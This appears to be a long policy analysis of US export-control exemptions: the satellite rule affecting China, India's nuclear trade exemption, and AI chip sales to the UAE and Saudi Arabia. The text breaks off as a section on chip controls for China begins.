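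Foreign companies could avoid American export controls by buying parts elsewhere. They advertised their satellites as "ITAR-free", after the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which govern the munitions list. In 2007 a Chinese rocket launched Chinasat 6B, which its European maker had sold as free of controlled American parts. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) concluded that uncertainty about American licences had encouraged other countries to develop such satellites.

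The most widely cited evidence of lost sales came from the Satellite Industry Association, which wanted Commerce to regain control. The association compared American and European orders for commercial satellites in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on Earth. According to figures that CRS reported, the American share fell from 76 per cent (19 orders) in 1997 to 45 per cent (13 orders) in 2000, which implies that European orders rose from 6 to about 16.

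The rule cannot explain all of that change. The association measured the fall from a peak year, and the new licensing system took effect only in March 1999. With so few orders, a handful of contracts could change the share a lot. Foreign manufacturers were also improving, so they would probably have won some business anyway.

Defenders of the rule pointed out that demand for satellites fell worldwide. Commercial launches dropped from 35 in 2000 to 16 in 2001, which helps explain why American manufacturers struggled afterwards, but not why their market share had already fallen. Defenders also cited a June 2001 government audit, which found that the State and Commerce departments took about the same time to process licences. If so, delay was probably not the main problem, though customers could still worry that Washington would block a later sale.

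In a survey of the space industry by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, companies also said export controls had made them less competitive, though many did not understand the rules. American companies probably lost orders because of the rule, but none of this evidence shows how many.

In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licence applications for satellite parts going to 36 friendly countries. It approved 95.7 per cent without conditions, and only 0.3 per cent were refused or sent back for more information. Most of this administrative work went into reviewing sales that posed little risk.

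### Why China stayed excluded in 2013

In a 2012 study that Congress had requested in an earlier defence act, the Departments of Defense and State found that treating ordinary commercial satellites as munitions provided "no noticeable benefit to national security". They asked Congress to let the president once again decide which export control list satellites belonged on. In May the House added a provision that reformers wanted to its defence bill, The Space Review reported. Barack Obama signed the final act on 2 January 2013.

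The act allowed the president to move satellites and their parts back to Commerce licensing. It also barred exporting those items to China, North Korea and states that sponsor terrorism, or launching them there. The president could waive the ban case by case if he first notified Congress.

The two departments justified treating China differently by saying that it actively sought American space technology for military use and had not kept its promises to stop spreading missile technology. They also warned that foreign engineers can learn more from talking to American experts than from taking a satellite apart.

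The Tiananmen sanctions would still stop China from launching an American satellite, but once American parts had left the munitions list, the sanctions would not stop a European company from putting them in a satellite bound for China. Partly for this reason, the departments proposed that a European satellite with even one specially designed American connector should need a US licence to go to China, and that officials should normally refuse it.

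They did not propose a similar ban for Russia, although they worried that Russia would also divert civilian space technology to its military. Russia already had advanced rockets and missiles, so it had less to learn from American companies. The United States also relied on Russian rockets to reach the International Space Station.

### Whether the rule met its security aim

Todd Tiahrt, the former congressman who voted for the 1998 measure, cited it in Townhall in November 2026 as a reason to reject new laws on chip exports. He argued that the administration could not correct the satellite rule when its costs became clear, because Congress had written it into statute. The 2012 study supports him on that point, but he does not mention that it also recommended keeping strict controls on China and continuing to supervise technical exchanges at foreign launches.

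The restrictions helped end the launches that had brought American and Chinese engineers together, but Congress acted too late to prevent the exchanges of 1995 and 1996. By October 2003 China had reported 28 successful launches in a row since the failures. That record is consistent with the advice having helped, though China had also tightened its own quality control.

The rule was less effective at keeping satellites from China, which could buy them from Europe or build its own. In January 2000, China launched Chinasat-22, which the press described as its first satellite for a new military communications network.

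Congress could have pursued most of its security aim without controlling sales to allies the same way. The president could already stop Chinese launches by refusing waivers, and a law aimed at China could have required monitors and kept American parts out of satellites going there. The satellite case is therefore a stronger argument against rules that burden sales to every country, as the proposed Chip Security Act might, than against a law that restricts only sales to China.

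## India's lasting exemption from nuclear trade rules

Congress undid Clinton's satellite policy within three years, but the exemption that lets India buy foreign reactors and uranium has lasted since 2008. India built nuclear weapons outside the treaty meant to stop their spread, and for most of three decades the United States led the effort to deny India nuclear technology. George W. Bush, who wanted India as a partner, then persuaded Congress and 44 other governments to grant the exemption.

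### How India's first test produced the rule

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it called peaceful. Canada had supplied the research reactor that produced the plutonium, and the United States had supplied the reactor's heavy water. *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (Kerr, 2012), a study for the US Congress, describes the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a direct American response to the test. The group's members follow its guidelines voluntarily.

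In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted a requirement for "full-scope safeguards". A country without recognised nuclear-weapon status could buy reactors or fuel only if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, could check all its nuclear material. Inspecting only the imported items was no longer enough. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, the countries that tested a device before 1967. India refused to join the treaty because it considered it discriminatory, and could have met the suppliers' rule only by opening its weapons programme to inspectors.

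Congress had imposed the same condition on American exports in 1978. President Carter still sent two more shipments of uranium to Tarapur, a power station that American companies had built, and the Senate came within two votes of stopping him. American supplies ended after 1980. France, China and Russia then fuelled Tarapur in turn, until Russia suspended deliveries in 2004 because other members of the group objected.

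### The bargain, step by step

| Date | Step | Who had to agree |
|---|---|---|
| July 2005 | Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announce the bargain | The two governments |
| March 2006 | India divides its civil reactors from its military ones | The two governments |
| December 2006 | The Hyde Act lets the president set aside parts of American nuclear export law | Congress |
| August 2008 | The IAEA approves an inspection agreement with India | The agency's board |
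| September 2008 | The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempts India | All 45 members |
| October 2008 | Congress approves the bilateral trade agreement | Congress |
| December 2008 | The agreement enters into force | The two governments |

In the joint statement of July 2005, Bush promised to seek changes to American law and international rules. India agreed to open its civil facilities to inspection, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and follow the suppliers' export guidelines. It also agreed not to sell technology for enrichment or reprocessing (extracting plutonium from used fuel) to countries that lacked it. The Indian embassy acknowledged that, apart from the inspections, these commitments were largely existing policy.

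India then named 14 of its 22 existing and planned power reactors as civil. Inspectors already had access to six of these, so the plan opened eight more. India kept the remaining eight power reactors, its enrichment plants and most of its reprocessing plants closed to inspectors. It alone would decide how to classify future reactors.

Congress passed the Hyde Act by large majorities in 2006. It allowed the president to exempt an agreement with India from the full-scope safeguards requirement, from Congress's review of individual exports and from the penalties for India's 1998 tests and continuing weapons work. The president first had to certify that India had met several conditions and that the Nuclear Suppliers Group had agreed by consensus. The act barred most exports for enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water production, and India still risked a cut-off if it tested again.

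The deal nearly failed in New Delhi. The communist and other left-wing parties that kept Singh's coalition in power withdrew their support in July 2008 because they believed the deal would draw India into a "strategic alliance" with Washington. Singh won a confidence vote by 275 to 256, and the IAEA's board approved the inspection agreement ten days later.

### Whether Washington wanted India as a counterweight to China

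The public record shows that Bush wanted a strategic partnership with India, but it is much less clear that China was the reason. His administration had been considering such a partnership since 2001. Nicholas Burns, the State Department official who promoted the deal, told Congress that it rested on a "strategic vision". When senators asked why the partnership had to involve nuclear trade, he answered that India had made this "the central issue". By his account, India made the exemption a condition of closer relations.

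Officials rarely mentioned China when defending the deal, but others did. An academic witness at a House hearing in November 2005 subtitled her testimony "A Hedge Against a Rising China?". Condoleezza Rice, who as secretary of state steered the agreement through Congress, had argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2000 that China took India into account in its calculations and that America should too. It is reasonable to infer that concern about China made India more valuable to Washington, but these statements do not prove it.

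The administration also promoted nuclear trade as a way to reduce India's carbon dioxide emissions, according to Squassoni's (2006) earlier study for Congress, *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation With India*. Critics replied that nuclear power provided only 2.7 per cent of India's generating capacity and that efficiency or cleaner coal would cut emissions more. Jim Leach, a Republican congressman, supported warmer relations but suggested backing India for a permanent seat on the UN Security Council instead of nuclear trade.

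American companies also hoped for large contracts. On 10 September 2008, the day Bush sent the agreement to Congress, India's foreign secretary wrote that India intended to discuss building at least 10,000 megawatts of American reactors, more than double its nuclear capacity at the time. Hopes for these sales probably helped win votes, but they do not explain why Washington kept supporting the exemption during the many years when American companies built no reactors in India.

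### How six reluctant governments came to agree

The United States gave the Nuclear Suppliers Group its first draft of the exemption in March 2006. The version it submitted in August 2008 was weaker because it dropped a requirement that exporters be satisfied India was still keeping its commitments. At a meeting that month, Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland pressed for conditions. New Zealand's disarmament minister counted about 50 proposed amendments. Several countries wanted an explicit ban on enrichment and reprocessing exports, and a guarantee that nuclear trade would stop if India tested a weapon.

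The members met again in Vienna from 4 to 6 September. On the second day India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, restated his country's policies on nuclear testing, disarmament and exports. Several governments later said his statement had been decisive in persuading them to agree, but Kerr points out that it contained no new commitment. The day before Mukherjee spoke, a spokesman for India's ruling party had said India was ready to test "a hundred times" if the national interest required it.

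The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) records a consensus without describing how members reached it. WILPF, a women's peace organisation that opposed the exemption, attributed the consensus to "strong-arm pressure" by the United States on the six governments. This is an opponent's account, but it fits the outcome better than the idea that Mukherjee persuaded them. He offered nothing new, though his statement gave them something to cite at home.

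The Nuclear Suppliers Group's final text, *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008), allows members to sell nuclear goods to India for peaceful use in inspected facilities. It is "based on" India's commitments, including the test moratorium, but contains no provision ending the exemption if India breaks one. Any member can call a meeting if it believes circumstances have changed. The text merely kept the existing guidelines on enrichment and reprocessing, which asked suppliers to exercise restraint.

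The reluctant governments added their own interpretations of the exemption. New Zealand declared that an Indian nuclear test would make it "null and void", and Ireland said it understood that no member planned to sell India enrichment or reprocessing technology. These governments got part of what they had wanted in June 2011, when the group made treaty membership a condition of receiving such technology. Rice had promised a leading congressman that Washington would seek a ban on selling it to countries outside the treaty. The suppliers therefore tightened the rule for the most dangerous technology three years after the exemption, when apparently none of them intended to sell it to India.

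### What critics and defenders predicted

The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called the exemption "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". Critics expected harm of three kinds:

- India would burn imported uranium in its power stations and save its own scarce uranium for weapons.
- Other suppliers would demand similar treatment for their own partners, above all China for Pakistan.
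- Countries that had given up nuclear weapons in return for civil technology would see India receive the technology without giving up anything, and would be less willing to accept new restrictions.

WILPF went further and said the exemption violated the treaty's rules. That is doubtful, because the treaty requires inspection of nuclear goods sold to countries without recognised weapons status but does not explicitly forbid trade with countries outside it. Critics had a better argument under the treaty's first article, which forbids the recognised nuclear powers to assist any other state's weapons programme "in any way". Defenders could answer that the negotiators knew a country outside the treaty might import fuel under inspection and keep its own for bombs.

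Bush's officials predicted that the deal would bring India into the "nonproliferation mainstream". They argued that decades of isolation had failed to disarm India, that India had a good record of not spreading nuclear technology, and that it was better to inspect more of its reactors than only a few. In his *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008), Singh said the exemption recognised India's "impeccable non-proliferation credentials".

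### More inspections and more warheads

The prediction about inspections was largely correct. India's agreement with the IAEA took effect in May 2009, and by April 2026 India was importing fuel for 16 reactors. Suppliers may send fuel only to inspected facilities, so inspectors must now have access to at least 16 reactors, up from six before the deal.

Those inspections can detect the diversion of nuclear material but not the transfer of knowledge, so engineers who learn to run an inspected reactor better can use the same methods in a similar military one. India also signed an Additional Protocol, a type of agreement that usually gives inspectors wider access, but India's version only requires it to report nuclear exports.

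India also moved closer to the export control system. It adopted the suppliers' guidelines and, between 2016 and 2018, joined other groups that coordinate controls on missile, military and chemical technology. It also voted with the United States against Iran at the IAEA in 2005, 2006 and 2009. But the American ambassador had warned before the 2006 vote that Congress would reject the nuclear deal if India did not support Washington, so that vote may show American leverage before the exemption more than any effect of granting it.

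The critics were also right that India would build more weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that India had 60 to 70 warheads at the start of 2009 and about 180 at the start of 2025. It is much less certain that imported uranium made this possible. In 2005 K. Subrahmanyam, a leading Indian strategist, had recommended what critics feared, that India classify as many reactors as possible as civil and save its own uranium for weapons. A panel of nuclear experts concluded in 2006 that competition for uranium was limiting India's production of weapons-grade plutonium.

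Ashley Tellis, who advised the American negotiators, disagreed. He calculated that India could make enough plutonium for more than 2,000 weapons by using its own uranium in its eight uninspected reactors. If he was right, India did not need imports to reach 180 warheads. The institute's estimate for Pakistan also rose over the same period, from about 60 warheads to about 170, although Pakistan received no exemption. The two countries' rivalry could therefore explain much of India's growth. Still, imported fuel meant that India would not have to choose between electricity and weapons if its own uranium ran short.

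The exemption may have encouraged Pakistan to expand its arsenal. Since 2009 Pakistan has blocked negotiations on a treaty to end the production of material for nuclear weapons, and its diplomats have cited India's special treatment. India promised in 2005 to support such a treaty, but it can keep that promise and continue producing plutonium while the talks remain blocked.

Damage to the Non-Proliferation Treaty is harder to measure. In 2010 its members urged one another to ensure that their exports complied with the treaty, while several of them were signing nuclear agreements with India. This was inconsistent, but it does not show that any government refused new restrictions because of India.

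### China's reactors for Pakistan

Before China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, it had built one power reactor at Chashma in Pakistan and agreed to build a second. Once it joined, the group's rules barred new reactor sales to Pakistan because Pakistan, like India, has nuclear weapons and remains outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China still agreed to supply two more reactors at Chashma, which started up in 2016 and 2017, and two much larger ones near Karachi, which started up in 2021 and 2022. Construction of another at Chashma began in late 2024.

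During the debate over India, China reportedly favoured general criteria that other countries could meet. It joined the consensus in 2008 but did not seek an equivalent exemption for Pakistan. It argued that an agreement it had made with Pakistan before joining the group already covered the later reactors, which the United States disputed. In effect, China relaxed the rule for its partner by reinterpreting it without asking the other members.

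The sales fit the critics' prediction, but China had supplied Pakistan before Bush made his offer to India and might have continued anyway. The exemption most likely made it harder for the United States to object when China favoured Pakistan, because the United States had just obtained special treatment for its own partner. Such an exception weakens the mutual restraint that Coe and Vaynman describe.

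### India's blocked membership bid

India can buy from members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group but has no say in the group's rules. Barack Obama announced in November 2010 that the United States would support India's full membership. Members discussed it in 2011 and 2012 without reaching a decision, and they have not admitted India since. The main obstacle is China, which objects that India has not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and insists that any route open to India must also be open to Pakistan, which applied in May 2016.

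Mark Hibbs, a specialist on nuclear trade, reported in 2024 that several significant suppliers besides China, in Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific region, did not want to admit India to the Nuclear Suppliers Group yet, even though some supported its membership in principle. They had found it difficult to work with India in the other export control groups. India is still campaigning for membership. According to the India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*, Prime Minister Narendra Modi won another expression of support during a state visit to Slovakia.

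The defenders' prediction that India would enter the system has therefore only partly come true. The blocked membership bid also matters for any future reversal, because as a member India could veto a proposal to restore the old rule against itself.

### How Indian law delayed American sales

India's parliament passed a law in 2010 that made a reactor's suppliers, as well as its operator, liable for damage from an accident. American companies were unwilling to accept that risk. Westinghouse agreed in 2012 to negotiate preliminary work on a site, but no American company had built a reactor in India under the US-India nuclear agreement by mid-2026.

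Both governments have recently removed obstacles to nuclear trade. In January 2025 the United States took three Indian nuclear organisations off a list of foreign bodies subject to special export restrictions. Two months later it authorised Holtec, an American company, to share small-reactor technology with Indian firms. In December 2025 India replaced its nuclear liability law with the SHANTI Act, which also opened nuclear power to private companies. ETV Bharat's *Strong Supply Chains, Talent Make India Perfect Partner For US* (2026) quotes Maria Korsnick, who heads the American nuclear industry's main association, as saying the new law appears to solve the liability problem. She had just taken a 20-member delegation to India. The country plans to expand its nuclear capacity from 8.78 gigawatts to 100 by 2047.

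American companies thus had little to lose from a reversal during the exemption's first 17 years, but they may soon have much more to lose. The long delay is also evidence that lobbying alone did not preserve the exemption. The United States maintained it, and campaigned for India to join the suppliers' group, while French and Russian companies were better placed to sell.

### What a new Indian test would trigger

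An Indian nuclear test is the one clear trigger in American law for restoring the restrictions. The Atomic Energy Act would then require nuclear exports to India to stop, unless the president determined that stopping them would seriously harm non-proliferation aims or national security. Congress would have 60 days of session to overrule that decision by joint resolution, which the president could veto.

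The bilateral agreement does not mention testing. Either government can end it with a year's notice and stop cooperating sooner if talks fail. The United States could also demand the return of what it had supplied. But the two sides must first consider whether a "changed security environment" or similar actions by other states led to the dispute. If India tested after China or Pakistan did, it could use this clause to argue that trade should continue, though the United States would not have to agree.

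India also prepared for a cut-off in fuel supplies. The United States promised to support a strategic reserve of fuel for Indian reactors and to work with other suppliers if deliveries stopped. The Bush administration told Congress that these assurances were not legally binding and would not protect India after a nuclear test. But a spokesman for India's ruling party said in 2008 that reserves would let the reactors keep running if other countries stopped cooperating because of a test.

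### Why other suppliers make a reversal difficult

Even an Indian nuclear test would not automatically end the exemption, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus. Members could call a meeting after a test, but any one of them could block a joint decision to cut off trade. By contrast, the United States can change its AI chip agreements with Gulf states on its own.

After the exemption, other countries moved quickly to make nuclear deals with India. France signed an agreement on 30 September 2008, before Congress had finished approving the American one, and a French company later delivered 300 tonnes of uranium. Kazakhstan also began supplying uranium, and Canada, whose reactor had produced the plutonium for India's first test, agreed in 2010 to allow uranium sales to India. Russia, which was building two reactors at Kudankulam in southern India, initialled an agreement in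 2009 under which it would keep supplying fuel even if the agreement ended.

If the United States restored its own restrictions, India could no longer buy American reactors but could keep operating its existing ones. Washington would damage the partnership, and future orders would go to France and Russia. The 2008 act that approved the agreement makes it American policy to try to stop other suppliers from replacing American supplies, but those suppliers are not obliged to comply.

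If the suppliers reversed the exemption, they might also lose the inspections they gained. The head of India's Atomic Energy Commission said in 2008 that India would classify a facility as civil only if it benefited from foreign cooperation. The preamble to India's agreement with the IAEA allows India to take undefined "corrective measures" if foreign fuel stops arriving, and some observers feared this meant removing reactors from inspection. The agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, replied that the agreement's specific rules on ending inspections take precedence over the preamble. His reading may be legally correct, but the suppliers would have to rely on India accepting it during a dispute.

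India can enlarge its nuclear arsenal without triggering the American cut-off in nuclear trade. A weapons test would trigger it, but India has not tested since 1998, so nobody has yet had to decide whether to enforce it. The United States still wants India's help in Asia, and its presidents do not have to certify each year that India is restraining its weapons programme, as they once had to do for Pakistan.

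## AI chips for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The United States can change its limits on selling American AI chips to the Gulf without other countries' agreement, which India's nuclear exemption required. It restricted these sales in 2023 and then relaxed the limits in steps. By late 2026 the Emirati company G42 could import advanced chips without a licence, though only until April 2027.

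### What G42 gave up for its first licences

After closing off direct sales to China in 2022, American officials worried that Chinese organisations would get the same computing power by renting it over the internet from foreign data centres, or by building data centres abroad through shell companies. In 2023 the Biden administration therefore began requiring licences for chip sales to several more countries, as the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) explains. The list included the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, which had close ties with China and the money to build data centres on a large scale.

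After months of negotiation, G42 gave up its Chinese holdings and Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner. Washington granted some licences in return. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and the two companies signed a binding agreement on the secure and responsible use of AI to assure the US and UAE governments.

Washington got more from G42 than it had from Pakistan, which mostly made promises about its future conduct. But the security terms depended on export licences and a contract between companies. The Biden administration never reached the broader agreement it wanted with the Emirati government, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

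### The Diffusion Rule's groups, caps and conditions

Officials found it too slow to negotiate with one company at a time. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the administration published on 13 January 2025, set standard terms for the whole world and divided countries into three groups:

- Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, could buy chips almost without restriction.
- Most other countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, Israel and Poland, could buy up to a limit.
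- Countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, remained shut out.

Each country in the middle group was limited to the equivalent of 49,901 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the industry standard, in total through the end of 2027, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework* by CSIS, a Washington research institute. A government could double its country's limit by signing an agreement with the United States. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s for each company, needed no licence and did not count towards the limit.

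A company based in a middle-group country could go well beyond that country's limit if it qualified as a "national validated end user". Its own limit was then the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025, 270,000 at the end of 2026 and 320,000 at the end of 2027. To qualify, it had to make physical and cyber security commitments that American officials could verify, and promise not to use the chips to violate human rights, for example through mass surveillance. Officials would also look closely at its efforts to cut supply ties with China. The departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy would review each application.

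Large American cloud companies could get blanket permission to build abroad by meeting 19 requirements, such as vetting staff, reporting installations and disposing of old chips. They had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-group country. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a level no model had then reached.

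The rule in some ways eased restrictions on the Gulf states, which had previously needed a licence for any advanced chip. CSIS thought the UAE was well placed to qualify for the higher limits. Malaysia stood to lose far more because it had faced no such restriction and was building data centres quickly.

### From standard terms to separate deals

Companies were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025. Nvidia and Oracle had lobbied hard against it, and Oracle called it "the most destructive to ever hit the U.S. technology industry". Days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and promised "much simpler" guidance, according to the law firm Steptoe.

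After the decision, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) continued to enforce the 2023 licence requirement for sales to the Gulf. But it dropped the limits, the published security standards and the common route to approval, so officials could set different terms for each buyer. The rule containing those provisions remained in the regulations until BIS formally repealed it in November 2026.

Trump visited the Gulf the same week. The United States and the UAE signed an AI cooperation framework in which the Emiratis promised to match their investment in data centres at home with investment in American ones. The two countries also planned a 5-gigawatt data centre campus in the UAE. Its first large project, Stargate UAE, would use 1 gigawatt. Saudi Arabia launched a state-owned AI company, Humain, which agreed to buy 18,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips as the first part of a 500-megawatt expansion,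 according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

These plans were much larger than anything the Diffusion Rule had allowed Gulf companies. Steptoe estimated that one such company could have installed chips drawing at most about 0.2 gigawatts by 2027. The comparison is rough, because American companies were to use much of the Emirati campus and the rule gave them separate limits.

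The licences took another six months. On 19 November 2025, during a visit to Washington by the Saudi crown prince, the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, which are advanced Blackwell chips. Business Recorder put the value of each approval at about $1 billion.

By CSIS's conversion, 35,000 GB300s have about as much computing power as 133,000 H100s. That is more than two and a half times the Diffusion Rule's basic limit for a country, but only about half of what one qualifying company could have installed by the end of 2026. The first licences were therefore not especially large by the old rule's standards. On the same day, however, Humain announced a plan to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, which was large by those standards.

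The larger change was in the conditions, which the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* described only as "rigorous security and reporting requirements". *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that BIS was "engaging" with both companies about the requirements, which suggests that some details were still open when the department announced the sales.

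### How the UAE got its exemption

In July 2026 BIS went further for the UAE. It took the country off its lists of countries that raise chemical weapons and missile concerns and put it in Country Group A:5, which includes the closest American partners on export controls. The change made it easier to export many other goods to the UAE, including military items and satellites, and ended restrictions on American support for Emirati drone programmes.

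BIS treated AI chips separately. Its existing licence requirement applied to certain country groups, so moving the UAE to a better group could have freed every buyer there. To prevent this, BIS kept a requirement for the UAE alone and exempted a list of approved buyers, which it published in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026):

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces but not state-owned companies;
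- G42 and its cloud division, Core42, until 6 April 2027;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries.

In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security cited the UAE's status as a major defence partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against Iran. Two years earlier, Biden's officials had relaxed the rule for G42 to draw it away from Chinese suppliers. By 2026, the official reasons had little to do with China, and Washington was rewarding the UAE for help against Iran. A government's reasons for favouring a partner can therefore change while it relaxes the rules further.

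Saudi Arabia got no such exemption, and Humain still needs licences.

### Whether the Gulf would have turned to China

Supporters see the sales as a way to keep the Gulf within an American technology system. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) treats the November approvals as part of a wider "Compute Diplomacy" and values them partly as a precedent for later deals. A country that builds its data centres around Nvidia chips has less reason to buy from Huawei, and an American licence gives Washington a say in how the buyer protects the chips. G42's break with its Chinese suppliers is good evidence that this approach can work.

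Washington may not have had to be so generous. In January 2025 American officials saw no evidence that China could export large numbers of AI chips, and Huawei did not appear to have built any data centre abroad with its own advanced chips. The Gulf states therefore had few alternatives in the short term, and the United States had room to insist on strict terms. CSIS was more concerned about a gradual loss of influence, in which countries that resented American limits would develop their own, less advanced systems and rely on open models from China.

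Supporters can also point to money and military cooperation, which are real benefits but do not make the chips any safer. The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and the American bases it hosts became more important after the war with Iran began.

### Diversion, autocracy and private interests

Critics' oldest objection is that chips or computing power could reach China. Steptoe warned in May 2025 that separate deals would fragment enforcement and make chips easier to divert. It cited a 2023 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a research institute, that smugglers could bring up to 12,500 chips a year into China.

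Chips are hard to smuggle out of a large, well-known data centre because inspectors can count them. Remote access is harder to detect, since a Chinese customer can rent computing power while every chip stays in place. BIS once advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, which made the private conditions in Gulf licences especially important. The November 2026 rule now limits Chinese companies' rental of computing power from data centres worldwide, including in the Gulf.

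A second objection is that the buyers are autocracies. Before the May 2025 agreements, the Carnegie Endowment analysts warned against moving a technology that could transform surveillance and weapons development to states that do not share American interests or values. Safeguards against diversion to China do not address this risk, because the UAE could misuse the chips itself. The Diffusion Rule would have required Gulf companies to give assurances about human rights. The July 2026 rule does not require equivalent assurances from G42, and it lets the Emirati armed forces and other government agencies import AI chips without a licence.

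The third objection concerns the president's family. In the July rule, BIS promised to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, an investment firm backed by the Emirati state. MGX had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using USD1, a dollar-pegged digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, which is affiliated with the Trump family. According to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to testify about it.

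These facts establish a conflict of interest but do not prove that the payment influenced the rule. The Biden administration had also approved chips for the UAE, and the war with Iran gave Washington another reason to favour the country. But the Diffusion Rule would have required MGX to meet the same published criteria as its competitors. A private motive is much harder to rule out when officials can favour a firm by name without explaining why.

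### Which security conditions survived

| Condition | Diffusion Rule | Gulf arrangements in late 2026 | Who can enforce it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chips | Published limits for countries and companies | A number in each of Humain's licences; no published limit for G42 while its approval lasts | BIS |
| Data centre security | Published standards that companies had to meet before approval | Unpublished conditions in the 2025 licences; Microsoft's agreement with G42 | BIS for the licences; the companies for their contract |
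| No diversion to China | Reporting, customer checks and scrutiny of Chinese suppliers | General controls on prohibited users and uses, including remote access | BIS, with help from Gulf authorities |
| Human rights | Assurances from companies | None in the July rule | No one under that rule |
| Computing power kept in the United States | At least half for large American cloud companies | An Emirati promise of matching investment | The two governments, by negotiation |

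The ban on diversion survived best because it never depended on the Diffusion Rule. Approval does not excuse G42 from the general controls on who may use American technology and for what purpose. The law firm Skadden advised exporters to continue checking end users, end uses and sanctions, and to keep records (*BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, 2026). BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities.

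Security standards for data centres are harder to enforce without licences. A licence lets BIS attach conditions to particular shipments and refuse the next shipment if the buyer breaks them. The 2025 conditions presumably still cover the chips G42 bought under licence, but G42 no longer needs a licence for new ones. BIS can instead threaten to withdraw G42's approval, but withdrawal is more drastic than refusing one shipment.

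The commerce secretary now decides on new approvals within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which would have reviewed applications under the Diffusion Rule, have no formal role.

Public information about compliance comes mainly from parties that benefit from a favourable account. BIS describes the UAE as a regional leader in trade controls. G42 told EnterpriseAM, for *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), that it would continue to operate "in full compliance with all applicable requirements", while BIS did not answer the publication's questions. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* reported that Humain's Nvidia and AMD systems were already serving customers by September 2026. This confirms that the chips arrived but does not show who has access to them.

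### G42's deadline in April 2027

G42 and Core42 will lose their approval on 6 April 2027 unless they become "U.S. companies" or BIS approves them again. The rule does not define the phrase, and export control specialists told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a requirement. Meeting it might mean registering in an American state, selling a majority stake to an American company or putting the most sensitive operations under a separate board. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake.

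The deadline may be a security check, a way to extract more investment or an attempt to gain a stake in G42. An American owner would make G42 easier for the American government to control, but would damage one of its main products. G42 offers governments "sovereign AI", computing power they can use under their own laws, but American authorities with a warrant can demand data that American companies hold abroad.

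Officials will have to act before April to keep the exemption, as Congress had to when its waiver for Pakistan expired in 1987. They will face pressure to do so because Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake own shares in G42, and the UAE has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. If the exemption lapses, BIS can stop new shipments, but G42 will keep the chips it already has.

Washington has continued to approve chip sales to the region. *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (Wilkins) reports that on 23 November 2026 it announced approval for 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar, up to 200,000 of them for data centres owned by American companies and the rest for the state-owned company QAI. Saudi Arabia's Humain plans to add about 27,000 more Nvidia chips and wants 3 gigawatts of data centres by 2030. EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026) reports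 that Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, has just paid $2.6 billion for 49 per cent of Humain. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns the rest. Because Humain must apply for a licence each time it expands, Washington has more regular control over it than over G42, although it has given the UAE a higher status than Saudi Arabia.

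## AI chips for China, 2022 to 2026

Washington let the Gulf states have American chips because it wanted them as partners. From 2025 it also gave China better terms, without asking for help against a third state in return. China was still the rival that the chip controls were meant to slow. Between December 2025 and May 2026, American officials approved the sale of about 879,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies. Hardly any seem to have arrived, and in November 2026 Washington made it harder for Chinese companies to rent American chips abroad.

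### What the October 2022 controls were for

The US export controls of 7 October 2022 restricted China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them. Since then, American companies have generally needed a licence to sell China chips above certain performance limits, as NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) explains. The same rule restricted chipmaking equipment and exports for Chinese supercomputers.

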